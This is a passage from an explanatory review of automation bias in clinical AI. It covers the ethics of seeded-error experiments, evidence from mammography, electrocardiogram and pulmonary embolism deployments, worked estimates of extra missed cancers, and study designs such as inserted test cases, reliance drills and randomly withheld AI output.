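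### Consent, deception and debriefing

Withholding information is ethically different from giving false information. Sossavi's readers did not know the hypotheses about their behaviour, but they knew they were working with AI and had a summary of its failures. Consent under such incomplete disclosure is fairly easy to defend, because participants still know what they will do and what risks they run. A team that presents an invented system as real needs a stronger justification. It must show that the question matters and that a truthful design could not answer it.

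By that standard, some parts of a cover story are easier to justify than others. Bernstein's team had to call the sham AI real, or the radiologists would have had no reason to heed it. The team also falsely promised to compare the radiologists' performance, to encourage effort. A truthful request to read carefully might have worked almost as well, without making anyone worry about a senior colleague's opinion.

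The Common Rule, a US federal regulation, exempts some low-risk behavioural research with adults from full ethics review. Under section 45 CFR 46.104(d)(3), the intervention must be brief and harmless, participants must agree to it beforehand, and researchers must have no reason to expect that it will offend or embarrass them. Researchers can meet the section's privacy conditions by recording answers anonymously. If the study deceives participants about its nature or purposes, the exemption applies only if researchers tell them beforehand, not just afterwards, that they will be unaware of or misled about those matters, and they agree to the deception before taking part.

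A notice that some information may be false could make participants suspect the AI. Researchers can keep the notice general and give it to every group. Random assignment then keeps the comparison fair, although all participants may be somewhat more careful than they would be without the notice. The condition about embarrassment may also be hard to meet when experienced radiologists will learn that a fake program led them to miss cancers.

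Alternatively, an ethics board can approve a consent form that leaves something out. The Common Rule allows this if the risk is minimal, the research would not be practicable otherwise, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, researchers must give participants the missing information afterwards. Bernstein's study had approval from a hospital ethics board, and Gaube's team had an exemption under the Common Rule. The main text of the Gaube paper describes informed consent but no debriefing. Researchers can debrief participants even in an anonymous online survey, by putting the missing information on the last page.

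Debriefing matters more in medicine than in many psychology experiments because participants may apply a false lesson when they treat patients. A trainee who saw an apparently expert system label a malignant mass "benign" may remember the label. In a useful debriefing, researchers therefore give the correct answer for each false output. They also explain that they planted or selected the errors, so that participants don't judge a real product by them, and offer participants the chance to withdraw their data. All six of Bernstein's readers are among the paper's authors, so they eventually learned more than most participants do.

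## What is observed when clinicians use AI in routine care

Clinicians in a seeded-error study know that no patient depends on their answers, and they may read differently at work. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) examined this difference with nine experienced radiologists. They rated two enriched sets of screening mammograms mixed together, one that they had personally read in practice and one that none of them had read before. The researchers then compared the radiologists' decisions to recall women in the study with the original clinical decisions on the same mammograms.

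The radiologists performed significantly better in the clinic (p = 0.035) and differed less from one another there (p < 0.01). The choice of images could explain part of the gap. Most cancers known to a screening programme were found because a radiologist recalled the woman. If an enriched set consists mainly of such cancers, the clinical readings already have a sensitivity close to 100%, and a second reading can only look worse.

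Nobody in the experiment used AI, so it does not show whether readers follow wrong output more often in the laboratory or in the clinic. If readers miss 25% of cancers in the clinic and 35% in the laboratory, and wrong AI output adds 20 percentage points in both, a laboratory study will overstate the error rates with and without wrong output but measure the increase correctly. It would overstate the increase too if readers are less confident in the laboratory and therefore rely on the AI more. This is a reasonable concern, because Goddard's general practitioners switched answers more often when they were less confident.

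### What an outcome trial averages over

Randomised trials provide the strongest evidence from practice because they compare patient outcomes with and without AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, the Swedish screening trial. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (ratio 0.88, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

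This is good news for patients, but a sensitivity of 80.5% is an average over the cancers that the software marked and those that it missed:

change in sensitivity = (share of cancers marked × change on those) + (share of cancers missed × change on those)

The invented figures below assume that the software marks 85% of cancers. They match the trial's overall results almost exactly, both with and without automation bias.

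| | Found among cancers the AI marks | Found among cancers the AI misses | Found among all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 78% | 50% | 73.8% |
| With AI, no automation bias | 86% | 50% | 80.6% |
| With AI, strong automation bias | 90% | 27% | 80.6% |

In the last row, radiologists find only about half as many of the AI-missed cancers as they would have found alone. In a group the size of MASAI's, they would miss about 15 more cancers out of 420. Even if they found none of the cancers that the AI missed, they would still find 76.5% of all cancers, more than without AI. A trial can therefore show a clear benefit no matter how severe the automation bias is.

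An overall result of no benefit can be just as hard to interpret. Pesapane, writing in AuntMinnieEurope, recalls that American clinics widely adopted the older computer-aided detection software, and that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to find the assumed benefit. The software's marks may have changed very little, or gains on some cancers may have cancelled losses on others, as Povyakalo's team suspected had happened in the British trial.

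MASAI's design would also complicate an analysis of the missed cancers. The software marked suspicious areas and assigned each examination to one radiologist or two, while in the comparison group two radiologists read every examination. If a radiologist had a 40% chance of noticing a cancer that the software rated as low risk, the chance that at least one of two independent readers noticed it would be 64%. Sending the examination to a single reader would therefore lower the chance of detection by 24 percentage points, even if the software's rating influenced nobody.

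False alarms are also hard to trace in programme results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a meta-analysis, combines six comparisons of recall rates with and without AI. The pooled ratio is 0.95 (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.12), but the results range from 21% fewer recalls in an American practice to 13% more in a Spanish programme. The meta-analysis attributes the variation to each programme's threshold and its rules for settling disagreements. A programme with a higher threshold could therefore recall fewer healthy women even if its radiologists accepted every false alarm, because the AI would produce fewer of them.

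### Cancers that the software classed as normal

The German PRAIM study comes closer to measuring missed cancers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports data on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, where two radiologists read each examination. For every examination, each radiologist could choose between the usual viewing software and a viewer with AI. The AI analysed all the mammograms, but only radiologists who used its viewer saw the results.

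The researchers therefore know how the AI classified the examinations of women whose radiologists never saw its output. It tagged 57% of all examinations as "normal", and the radiologists found 45 cancers among these.

| Examinations that the AI tagged as normal | At least one radiologist used the AI viewer | Neither radiologist used it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of women | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference, per 1,000 | 51.9 | 50.9 |
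| Recalled, per 1,000 | 12.3 | 10.8 |
| Had a biopsy, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Found to have cancer, per 1,000 | 0.13 (20 women) | 0.23 (25 women) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers, but would have found 36 at the other radiologists' rate. Automation bias would produce such a shortfall. Chance is only a marginally plausible explanation, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.31 to 1.00.

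Selection is a better explanation. Examinations tagged as normal made up 59.4% of the AI group but only 53.3% of the other group, which Eisemann and colleagues attribute to the radiologists' reading behaviour. Radiologists evidently used the AI viewer more for examinations that looked easy. If they also preferred their usual software for normal-tagged examinations that looked odd, more cancers would be in the group without AI, even if the tag influenced no one. The researchers adjusted their main results for the AI's prediction and for which radiologists read the images. The counts of 20 and 25 are unadjusted, and adjusting them for the AI's prediction would not help because all these women had the same "normal" tag.

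The recalls also fit automation bias poorly. Radiologists reluctant to contradict a normal tag would be expected to send fewer women to the consensus conference, but those using AI sent slightly more. They might still have looked less carefully and referred the wrong women. The AI group's median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. However, normal mammograms are quicker to read anyway, and the researchers could not measure reading times without AI.

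Even if automation bias caused the whole shortfall, the loss would be 16 cancers among the 260,739 women in the AI group, or 0.06 per 1,000. The adjusted detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, a gain of 1.0 per 1,000, or about 16 times the loss. This supports using the software, although the table omits cancers that nobody found at screening and cancers in examinations that the AI neither tagged nor flagged.

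The same viewer had a "safety net" that worked like sequential reading. If a radiologist judged an examination unsuspicious but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to reconsider. Radiologists accepted 1,077 (48%) of the 2,233 alerts they saw. Of the 541 women recalled as a result, 204 (38%) had cancer, more than twice the share for recalls in general. The radiologists therefore had good reason to change their minds, although the other 337 recalls resemble commission errors. It is unknown how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct.

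To count missed cancers, researchers usually have to wait for interval cancers, which are an imperfect guide to omission errors. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a review of 46 interval cancers by radiologists who knew that cancer had later appeared. The AI had given 19 of them a low risk score. The reviewers found no sign of cancer on the original images in 12 of those 19 cases, so radiologists could have overlooked visible signs in at most seven.

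Software misses many of the cancers that radiologists miss, as it did in the older British trial. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* examines mammograms of women with earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips. Among 18 cancers that emerged after a negative screening result, the AI had marked the correct place in only three. Doctors found nine of the 18 through MRI, which can show cancers that a mammogram does not. A hospital that attributed the 15 unmarked cancers to automation bias would overstate the problem, perhaps greatly.

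### Wrong electrocardiogram readings

Older research on electrocardiograms followed false positives through to treatment. Electrocardiographs have long printed an automatic interpretation beside the trace, including reports of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that can cause strokes. *Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023) summarises a study of traces on which the computer had wrongly reported atrial fibrillation. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% of cases patients received unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent clots.

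These were commission errors with real consequences, since drugs that prevent clots can also cause serious bleeding. They are stronger evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory than most experiments with invented patients could provide. The rate is lower than in most of the experiments with false alarms. Lyell's students, for example, withheld a safe medicine after 64% of false alerts. That comparison is loose, because the students were less experienced and a doctor treating a real patient can repeat the test.

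The study also has no unaided baseline, so some of these clinicians might have made the same mistake without the printed interpretation. Because it begins with positive computer readings, it leaves out every patient whose atrial fibrillation the computer missed and so can't detect omission errors.

### Why agreement is not automation bias

Hospitals with modern AI systems can record the software's output and the clinician's decision for every patient. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) used such records to study pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. The study followed 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists in a large American health system that introduced the software at eight sites between 2019 and 2022. When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Otherwise, the scan kept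 its place and had a grey marker.

Radiologists agreed with 97% of the AI's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. High agreement on negative results would be expected even without deference to the AI, because most patients had no clot and radiologists working alone would have called most of the same scans negative. Nobody verified the negative scans, so it is unknown how many clots the AI missed or how many of those the radiologists caught. Agreement would be 97% if 3% of these scans contained a clot and radiologists found them all, making no omission errors. It would also be 97% if 5% contained a clot and radiologists found three in every five, missing 40% of the clots that the AI missed.

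Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year after its introduction but only 12% by the second year, and the rate then stayed roughly level. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer automation bias as one explanation. They also suggest that radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the system was accurate, or that hospitals may have encouraged them to agree with the AI to reduce missed diagnoses and liability.

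The same records could reflect successful learning or automation bias, depending on how many of the positive results were correct. If 88% were correct throughout, radiologists at first rejected at least 18 correct results in every 100 and could have learned to reject exactly the 12 wrong ones. If only 70% were correct, they could have begun by rejecting exactly the 30 wrong ones and ended up accepting at least 18 of them, as automation bias would predict.

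Follow-up scans provide limited verification. Among patients whose positive AI result the radiologist had rejected, only about one in 20 had another scan within 30 days. The published percentages correspond to 26 patients. On the second scan, the AI and the radiologist agreed that 17 had no clot and that 8 had one. The eight could include clots that the radiologist had missed, but a new clot can form in a month. An old clot can also dissolve. When the AI and the radiologist had both found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of follow-up scans.

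Radiologists also varied widely around this average. Five years after the system's introduction, the median radiologist rejected none of its positive results, while those at the 95th percentile rejected about half. The true spread is probably smaller, because each radiologist saw few positive results. A typical radiologist read about five of these scans a month, and the AI detected a clot in about one in ten, so a single rejection could change a radiologist's yearly rate by around 14 percentage points.

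Some data from practice suggest that clinicians rely on AI too little. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports on ScreenTrustCAD, a screening study of 54,991 women in which radiologists met to discuss suspicious cases. They recalled 14.2% of women whom only one radiologist had flagged, but 4.6% of women whom only the AI had flagged. Among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the AI had cancer, compared with 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist.

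The radiologists appear to have required much stronger evidence to recall a woman when only the AI had flagged her. They may also have been good at picking out the AI's few correct flags. Of every 1,000 women whom only the AI flagged, they recalled 46 and found about 10 cancers. If 1% of the other 954 had cancer, the radiologists dismissed nearly as many cancers as they found, but if almost none did, their suspicion was justified. When AuntMinnie described the results, the researchers had not yet analysed the interval cancers, which could help show how many cancers the radiologists had dismissed.

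Clinicians express similar scepticism when asked about AI. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists who used AI software to detect bleeding in the brain. About half (50.8%) trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 3.1% trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Fewer than one in five considered the false alarm rate acceptable.

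These answers are consistent with omission-type automation bias. A radiologist who distrusts the software's alerts may still relax when it flags nothing, because the lack of an alert matches a first impression that nothing is there. As with the pilots and the false fire message, the survey is better evidence of radiologists' opinions of the product than of how they use it.

Records from deployed language models are even harder to score. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that showed clinicians a red alert when it found a likely mistake in their notes. The researchers counted how often a visit ended with the alert still red, but an unresolved alert could mean that the clinician ignored good advice or correctly dismissed bad advice. When two physicians reviewed the notes for errors, their agreement on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect) was only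 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error. Such low agreement makes it very hard to identify the visits in which the tool was wrong, and even harder to identify those in which it misled a clinician.

### Consequences for patients

The most obvious difference between practice and a research session is that a mistake can hurt someone. This should make clinicians check more carefully and rely less on the AI. The better clinical performance in Gur's experiment fits that expectation, but other advantages of working in a clinic could also explain it. In the electrocardiogram study, clinicians responsible for real patients still made commission errors. Responsibility can also encourage one kind of reliance, because a doctor who fears missing a dangerous disease may accept a doubtful alarm to be safe. No study here varied the consequences while keeping the cases and AI output the same, so the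 size of the effect has not been measured.

### Records and colleagues

Clinicians in practice can usually open earlier scans and medical notes, which help them judge the AI's output. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which radiologists reading chest X-rays received AI predictions, contextual information about the patient, or both. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI predictions did not. This suggests that readers perform worse in studies that withhold records than they would at work. Access to records should therefore reduce reliance on wrong output, although the experiment did not test this with planted errors.

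Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. This is compatible with experiments in which readers follow wrong suggestions. If the best weight for the AI's prediction is 0.5 and a radiologist gives it 0.3, she uses it too little on average, but a wrong prediction still moves her almost a third of the way towards a wrong answer. The radiologists also treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, although both depend partly on the same image. This mistake makes a radiologist too confident when she and the software agree, including when the same shadow has misled both.

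Colleagues can catch errors, as second readers do in European breast screening, but how much protection they provide depends on whether they have seen the same AI output. Suppose two radiologists independently miss 20% of a group of cancers each. Both then miss the same 4%. If the AI fails to flag these cancers and this raises each radiologist's miss rate to 40%, both miss 16%, and more if they tend to be less careful on the same cases. That increase of 12 points is smaller than the 20 points for one radiologist, but the pair now misses four times as many cancers. In PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer for 59% of the women in the AI group, so the other could read without its influence. Nobody has tested whether this arrangement catches more of the AI's errors than showing the output to both.

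### Workload

A heavy workload should increase reliance on AI, since checking takes time. In older flight-simulator research, people were also worst at noticing automation failures when their workload was heavy. The evidence from deployed systems is weak. In the pulmonary embolism study, radiologists averaged 5.3 pulmonary embolism scans each per month before the AI was introduced and 10.4 afterwards. But the AI itself, the staff and the number of patients changed over the same years, and these figures exclude the rest of a radiologist's work.

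Comparing shifts avoids some of that difficulty. Radiologists rejected 18.5% of positive AI results during the day, 16.3% in the evening and 15.4% at night. Tired or busy readers would be expected to defer more at night, but the difference was not statistically significant. The weekend results point slightly the other way, since radiologists rejected 17.0% on weekends and 16.1% on weekdays. The night scans also included more emergency patients, for whom positive results may have been correct more often.

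### Long familiarity

Most participants in seeded-error studies use a system for an hour or two, whereas clinicians may use one for years. If the system seldom fails, clinicians will probably rely on it more as they become familiar with it, as Clauser warns in an editorial quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2026). The falling rejection rate in the pulmonary embolism study is consistent with this, but also with justified trust.

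People can also learn from experience where a system fails and what its messages mean, which may be why experienced users seemed to cope better with abstentions in Jabbour's experiment. In the primary care study, clinicians with the language model became less likely over time to trigger a red alert, apparently because they had learned to avoid common mistakes. This would reduce their errors whether or not they became better at spotting the tool's mistakes.

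Years of use may also change how well clinicians work alone. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy study in which doctors found adenomas (growths that can become cancerous) in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before they began to use AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods without randomisation, so other changes could explain the drop. A real loss of skill would affect how researchers should interpret excess error. Suppose doctors miss 30% of growths alone and 50% when a faulty AI marks nothing. After years of use, they miss 40% alone and still miss 50% with the faulty AI. The excess error has fallen from 20 percentage points to 10, although the doctors are no better at catching the AI's mistakes.

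### Liability

Michael Bernstein's experiment on keeping or deleting AI results raised the question of lawsuits, and he has since studied how jurors judge radiologists who disagree with an AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes his team's simulated malpractice trials. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain that the AI had flagged, and 72.9% of mock jurors sided with the patient. In another, the radiologist had missed a lung cancer that the AI had found, and 78.7% sided with the patient. Jurors sided with the patient less often when the AI had also missed the disease.

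Legal risk gives radiologists a reason to agree with the AI, whether its result is positive or negative. They have reason to accept even doubtful positive results, because an unnecessary follow-up scan is less likely to end in court than a missed cancer. Omission errors are also somewhat safer for the radiologist when the AI missed the same disease. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were less likely to rule against the radiologist, which weakened the pressure to agree.

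Schwartz and colleagues note, however, that legal scholars expect courts to hold physicians liable if they follow AI advice that conflicts with accepted standards of care. This risk should discourage physicians from following clearly wrong recommendations, but it does little to stop them from acting on a plausible false alarm.

How radiologists use AI also affects how jurors judge them. In a 2026 mock-jury experiment, nearly 75% of participants found that a radiologist who disagreed with the AI had breached the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it twice. Bernstein discussed what this means for hospitals in an interview with AJMC (2026). Reading twice, the legally safer routine, is a form of sequential reading if the first reading happens before the AI result appears. In that case, fear of lawsuits could make radiologists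 search each scan more thoroughly, provided they have time to read it twice.

All of these experiments measured jurors' decisions, and radiologists may not know or care how a mock jury would vote. Bernstein's earlier chest radiograph experiment is the closest test of radiologists themselves, but its readers faced no real legal risk. No study has yet tested whether liability changes how often clinicians accept wrong AI output in practice.

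## Estimating clinical harm from laboratory results

Clinical records rarely show how many cancers radiologists missed because the AI had not flagged them. Researchers can make a rough estimate by combining a laboratory result with two clinical figures:

extra missed disease = prevalence × AI's miss rate × excess omission

The first two factors give the share of patients whose disease the AI misses, and the excess omission applies only to them.

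Suppose that 6 in every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer, that the AI misses 10% of the cancers, and that the excess omission is the 32 percentage points Taib and colleagues found. The AI then misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women, and radiologists using it miss 0.19 more per 1,000 than they would alone (6 × 0.10 × 0.32). That is about one extra missed cancer for every 5,200 women screened.

The AI also helps radiologists find the cancers it flags, which may make up for this loss. It flags 5.4 of the 6 cancers, so radiologists break even if their sensitivity for flagged cancers rises by 3.6 percentage points (0.192 ÷ 5.4). In general:

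break-even gain = excess omission × AI's miss rate ÷ (1 − AI's miss rate)

Prevalence cancels out, so the required gain is the same for rare and common diseases. That gain seems achievable, since sensitivity for all cancers was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support in MASAI. But radiologists do not always act on a correct flag. In the double-reading experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers missed cancers in 45 readings, and in 13 of these the reader had dismissed a correct AI flag. In one example, the AI had marked a real cancer in one breast and a false one in the other.

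The table gives the extra missed cancers per 1,000 women, with the break-even gain in brackets. The miss rates of 6% and 26% come from the mammography software tested at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), at its two thresholds. Taib's result would fall to an excess of 14 points if a general reluctance to recall women explained the other 18.

| Excess omission | AI misses 6% | AI misses 10% | AI misses 26% |
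|---|---|---|---|
| 32 points | 0.12 (2.0 points) | 0.19 (3.6 points) | 0.50 (11.2 points) |
| 14 points | 0.05 (0.9 points) | 0.08 (1.6 points) | 0.22 (4.9 points) |
| 5 points | 0.02 (0.3 points) | 0.03 (0.6 points) | 0.08 (1.8 points) |

If the AI misses 10% of cancers, reducing the excess from 32 points to 14 lowers the estimate from 0.19 to 0.08. The software's threshold affects the estimate even more, because the AI misses over four times as many cancers at the higher threshold.

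Some published figures do not belong in the formula. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a study in which clinicians abandoned a correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. If this 6% is a share of all cases, multiplying it by the AI's miss rate would count the computer's errors twice.

### What the estimate assumes

The calculation assumes that the AI's errors in the laboratory are typical of its errors in practice. Taib's and Alberdi's teams used real misses, but neither used a random sample of them. The sample matters because readers can only lose cancers that they would otherwise have found. Taib's readers found 71% of the AI's missed cancers when working alone and lost 45% of those, or 32 points, when they used the AI. In the older British trial of computer-aided detection, most readers would have found only about 55% of the cancers that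 the software missed. Losing 45% of those would add 25 points to the miss rate, or 0.15 missed cancers per 1,000 women. Taib's 32 points is also a difference between two medians, but the formula needs an average.

Taib's false-alarm cases were unusual, as a comparison with the UCLA study shows. The UCLA software at its higher threshold wrongly flagged 14% of healthy women, or about 139 in every 1,000 women screened. Taib's readers, working alone, recalled 79% of the healthy women whom the AI had wrongly flagged. At that rate, the UCLA radiologists would have recalled 110 of the 139, but they recalled only about 67 healthy women per 1,000 in total. The two studies used different software in different countries, but the gap is too large to apply Taib's false-alarm result to ordinary screening.

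The estimate also assumes that clinicians rely on the AI just as much when its errors are rare. None of the clinical experiments described earlier compared different error rates. AHRQ, the US agency for research on health care quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if AI models rarely make errors. In the older flight-simulator research, operators monitored automation less well when its reliability was constant. If clinicians behave the same way, a test set with many AI errors will underestimate excess omission.

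The high prevalence in most test sets probably also leads to an underestimate. Gur's comparison of the clinic with the laboratory does not show whether this is so, because none of the radiologists used AI.

The remaining assumption is about workload, and the pulmonary embolism records gave only weak evidence about it. AHRQ points out that hospitals often introduce AI to save effort, and that clinicians may check its output less carefully to save that effort.

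### Test mammograms in a routine worklist

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested how radiologists read mammograms during ordinary work. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's screening worklist under fictitious names and numbers. Each case went to one of 14 radiologists, none of whom reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours.

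The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but 12% in the laboratory. They raised fewer false alarms in the clinic (20%) than in the laboratory (27%), though this difference was not significant. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists had missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

This is the opposite of Gur's result. Evans's comparison is fairer in one respect, because neither set of readings had helped to identify the cancers.

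The radiologists may have missed more cancers in the clinic only because they used a stricter threshold there, where cancer was rarer. In the signal detection model described earlier, a change of threshold that lowered false alarms from 27% to 20% would raise misses from 12% to only about 17%. Poorer search or judgement would have to explain the rest of the increase. But the clinical false alarm rate comes from just 50 readings. If the true rate was 11%, the lower end of its 95% confidence interval, the change of threshold alone would raise misses to 28%. Evans and colleagues also acknowledge that the clinic and the laboratory differed in ways other than prevalence.

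A hospital could measure automation bias this way by inserting cancers that its own AI had missed and randomly choosing which ones appear with the AI output. This would measure excess omission under nearly normal working conditions. Evans's mammograms carried marks from computer-aided detection software, but the paper does not report separate results for cancers the software missed.

If radiologists working alone miss 29% of such cancers, as Taib's readers did, the hospital would need about 68 cancers for an 80% chance of detecting a 32-point rise in the miss rate, and about 360 for a 14-point rise. At Evans's pace, one hospital would need about a year to insert 68 cancers and more than five years to insert 360, and correlation between readings would lengthen both periods. Inserting cases faster would make cancer noticeably more common among the cases radiologists read. Even Evans's 50 cancers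 raised prevalence from about 0.3% to 1%, so the inserted cancers must have outnumbered the real ones by more than two to one.

No patient's treatment depended on the test cases. The researchers kept the readings out of official records, and told a radiologist that a case was a test only if she tried to file a final abnormal report. All 14 radiologists had consented beforehand. The method adds work for the staff who prepare the cases and the radiologists who read them, and real patients may wait slightly longer. A hospital can limit the risk from this delay by using only worklists without urgent cases, as Evans's team did. The team suggests turning the method into a routine quality check.

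### Planting errors in live work

Airports already run a similar check on the security officers who screen bags. Threat image projection systems add a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the live image of a passenger's bag, record whether the screener spots it, and give feedback. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain that at many airports, under EU rules, screeners who detect too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

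A seeded-error study can overstate how often clinicians would catch real AI errors if the planted ones look fake. The same problem can arise in airport screening. At one European airport, screeners caught 88% of the planted threats. When 51 screeners rated a sample of 600 images, they judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene. The figure was 65% for loose items in trays but only 8% for bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic threat, they caught only about 82% of the others.

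Planted targets can also improve the performance they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 trials, 10% of which contained a T. They found more of these Ts when the researchers added 50 trials that all contained a T and gave feedback. In later experiments, the benefit extended mainly to targets resembling the planted ones, and the researchers attributed it to targets seeming more common. If a hospital planted many missed tumours, its radiologists might also search more carefully, and the results would underestimate automation bias in hospitals without planted cases. The effect may be small at Evans's pace, since Becker's added trials raised the share with a target to 25%.

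Threat image projection measures whether people find a planted object, but a test of automation bias needs false automated output. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes planting such output in live work. In its hypothetical example, a language model drafts doctors' emails to patients and, by design, inserts a small medical error into about one draft in a thousand. The email system blocks the false draft from being sent, and doctors can suspend the drills when a patient needs an urgent reply. Afterwards, the organisers tell doctors about their mistakes and remind them that the AI is often useful, so they don't start rejecting good advice.

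A doctor who handles 50 such drafts each working day would meet about a dozen planted errors a year, which is too few to judge an individual. A large department could still learn something from its combined results. Drills also record only whether the doctor accepted the error, not how the doctor would have done without AI. Hunter and colleagues define over-reliance as following AI advice on a problem that the person would have solved better alone. Treating an accepted error as over-reliance therefore assumes that doctors would rarely make such mistakes themselves, which is more plausible for routine emails than for difficult scans.

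Planting a false result on a current patient's scan would be much harder to justify. Nobody yet knows the correct diagnosis, so the hospital cannot be sure that the altered output is wrong or how much harm it could do. At a minimum, the hospital would have to hold the report until the scan had been read by a second radiologist who had not seen the false output. This would take extra staff time and could delay treatment.

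There appears to be no published example of a hospital planting AI errors in live clinical work. Hunter and colleagues report no trial of their drills. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* notes that no comparable experiment has yet exposed sonographers to deliberately wrong AI suggestions during real-time scanning. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends using intentionally wrong AI advice, but in training simulations.

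### Recording a decision before the AI appears

Hospitals can also study errors the AI makes on its own. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, then counting both harmful changes and corrections. In practice, the viewing software would hide the AI output until the radiologist had entered a first decision, and the researchers would add the correct diagnosis once a biopsy or follow-up revealed it.

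The thyroid review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients with ultrasound. Their biopsy recommendations were right 69.8% of the time before they saw the AI result and 69.2% afterwards. These averages don't show whether few operators changed their minds or whether corrections and new errors cancelled out. The software's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators, because each one gave it different images. So for live ultrasound, a hospital can't simply put a manufacturer's miss rate into the harm formula.

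This method measures the switching rate at clinical prevalence and workload. Like other sequential reading, it can't show how often radiologists search less when the AI output is visible from the start. It also needs many patients. In the illustration above, the AI would miss 30 cancers among 50,000 women. If radiologists first found 71% of these, or about 21, and then changed their minds as often as Taib's readers lost cancers, there would be only nine or ten harmful switches.

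The extra step takes time at every examination. Patients still benefit from the AI, because its output appears before the final report. The main danger is to a woman whose radiologist first decides to recall her and then changes the decision to "normal", since she may have no further tests. Sending every such case to another radiologist would protect her and reveal harmful switches sooner.

### Randomly withholding the AI output

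Researchers can instead randomize, case by case, whether the clinician sees the AI output. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) explains what this design can establish and applies it to a court in Wisconsin. An algorithm recommended cash bail or release without a deposit for every arrested person, but the judge saw its recommendation only in randomly selected cases.

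The judge's decision matched the algorithm's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when the judge saw the recommendation and in 69.9% when the judge did not. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points and did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. A court that recorded only the 75.5% figure could have greatly overestimated the algorithm's influence.

Random assignment also helps when researchers cannot check every decision. In screening, women whose scans look normal usually have no biopsy, so nobody knows how many cancers a group contains. But two large, randomly formed groups of equal size should contain about the same number. If 12 cancers later appear among women judged healthy by radiologists with AI, and 8 among those judged healthy by radiologists without it, the AI group had about four more missed cancers. This comparison assumes that the AI affects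 patients only through the clinician's decision. The assumption would fail if, for example, a woman learned her AI result and sought another scan.

Because the AI analyses every mammogram, researchers can measure excess omission in practice by comparing the groups on only the cancers it missed. However, if the AI misses 0.6 cancers per 1,000 women, collecting 68 missed cancers requires screening about 113,000 women, slightly more than MASAI enrolled, and collecting 360 requires about 600,000. Inserting known cancers into the worklist, as Evans did, requires far fewer readings.

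Jabbour's experiment with abstentions suggests that withholding the output on some cases may not fully recreate work without AI. Researchers could instead switch the AI off for whole days. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows that hospitals can randomise by day. This large English trial tested whether moving suspicious X-rays up the queue sped up lung cancer diagnosis, and found no significant effect. ReachMD reports that radiographs in both groups carried AI marks, so the trial can't show how much the marks influenced anyone. A Korean trial described in AuntMinnie's *AI improves lung nodule detection in health screening* is closer to the design needed here. Researchers built AI into a hospital's working image system to test whether it raised the detection of lung nodules.

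Withholding a useful AI can cause missed diagnoses. A safer design delays the AI's output instead. The trial uses the report the radiologist writes without AI, and the output then appears before anyone sends the patient a result.

### Auditing the AI's errors locally

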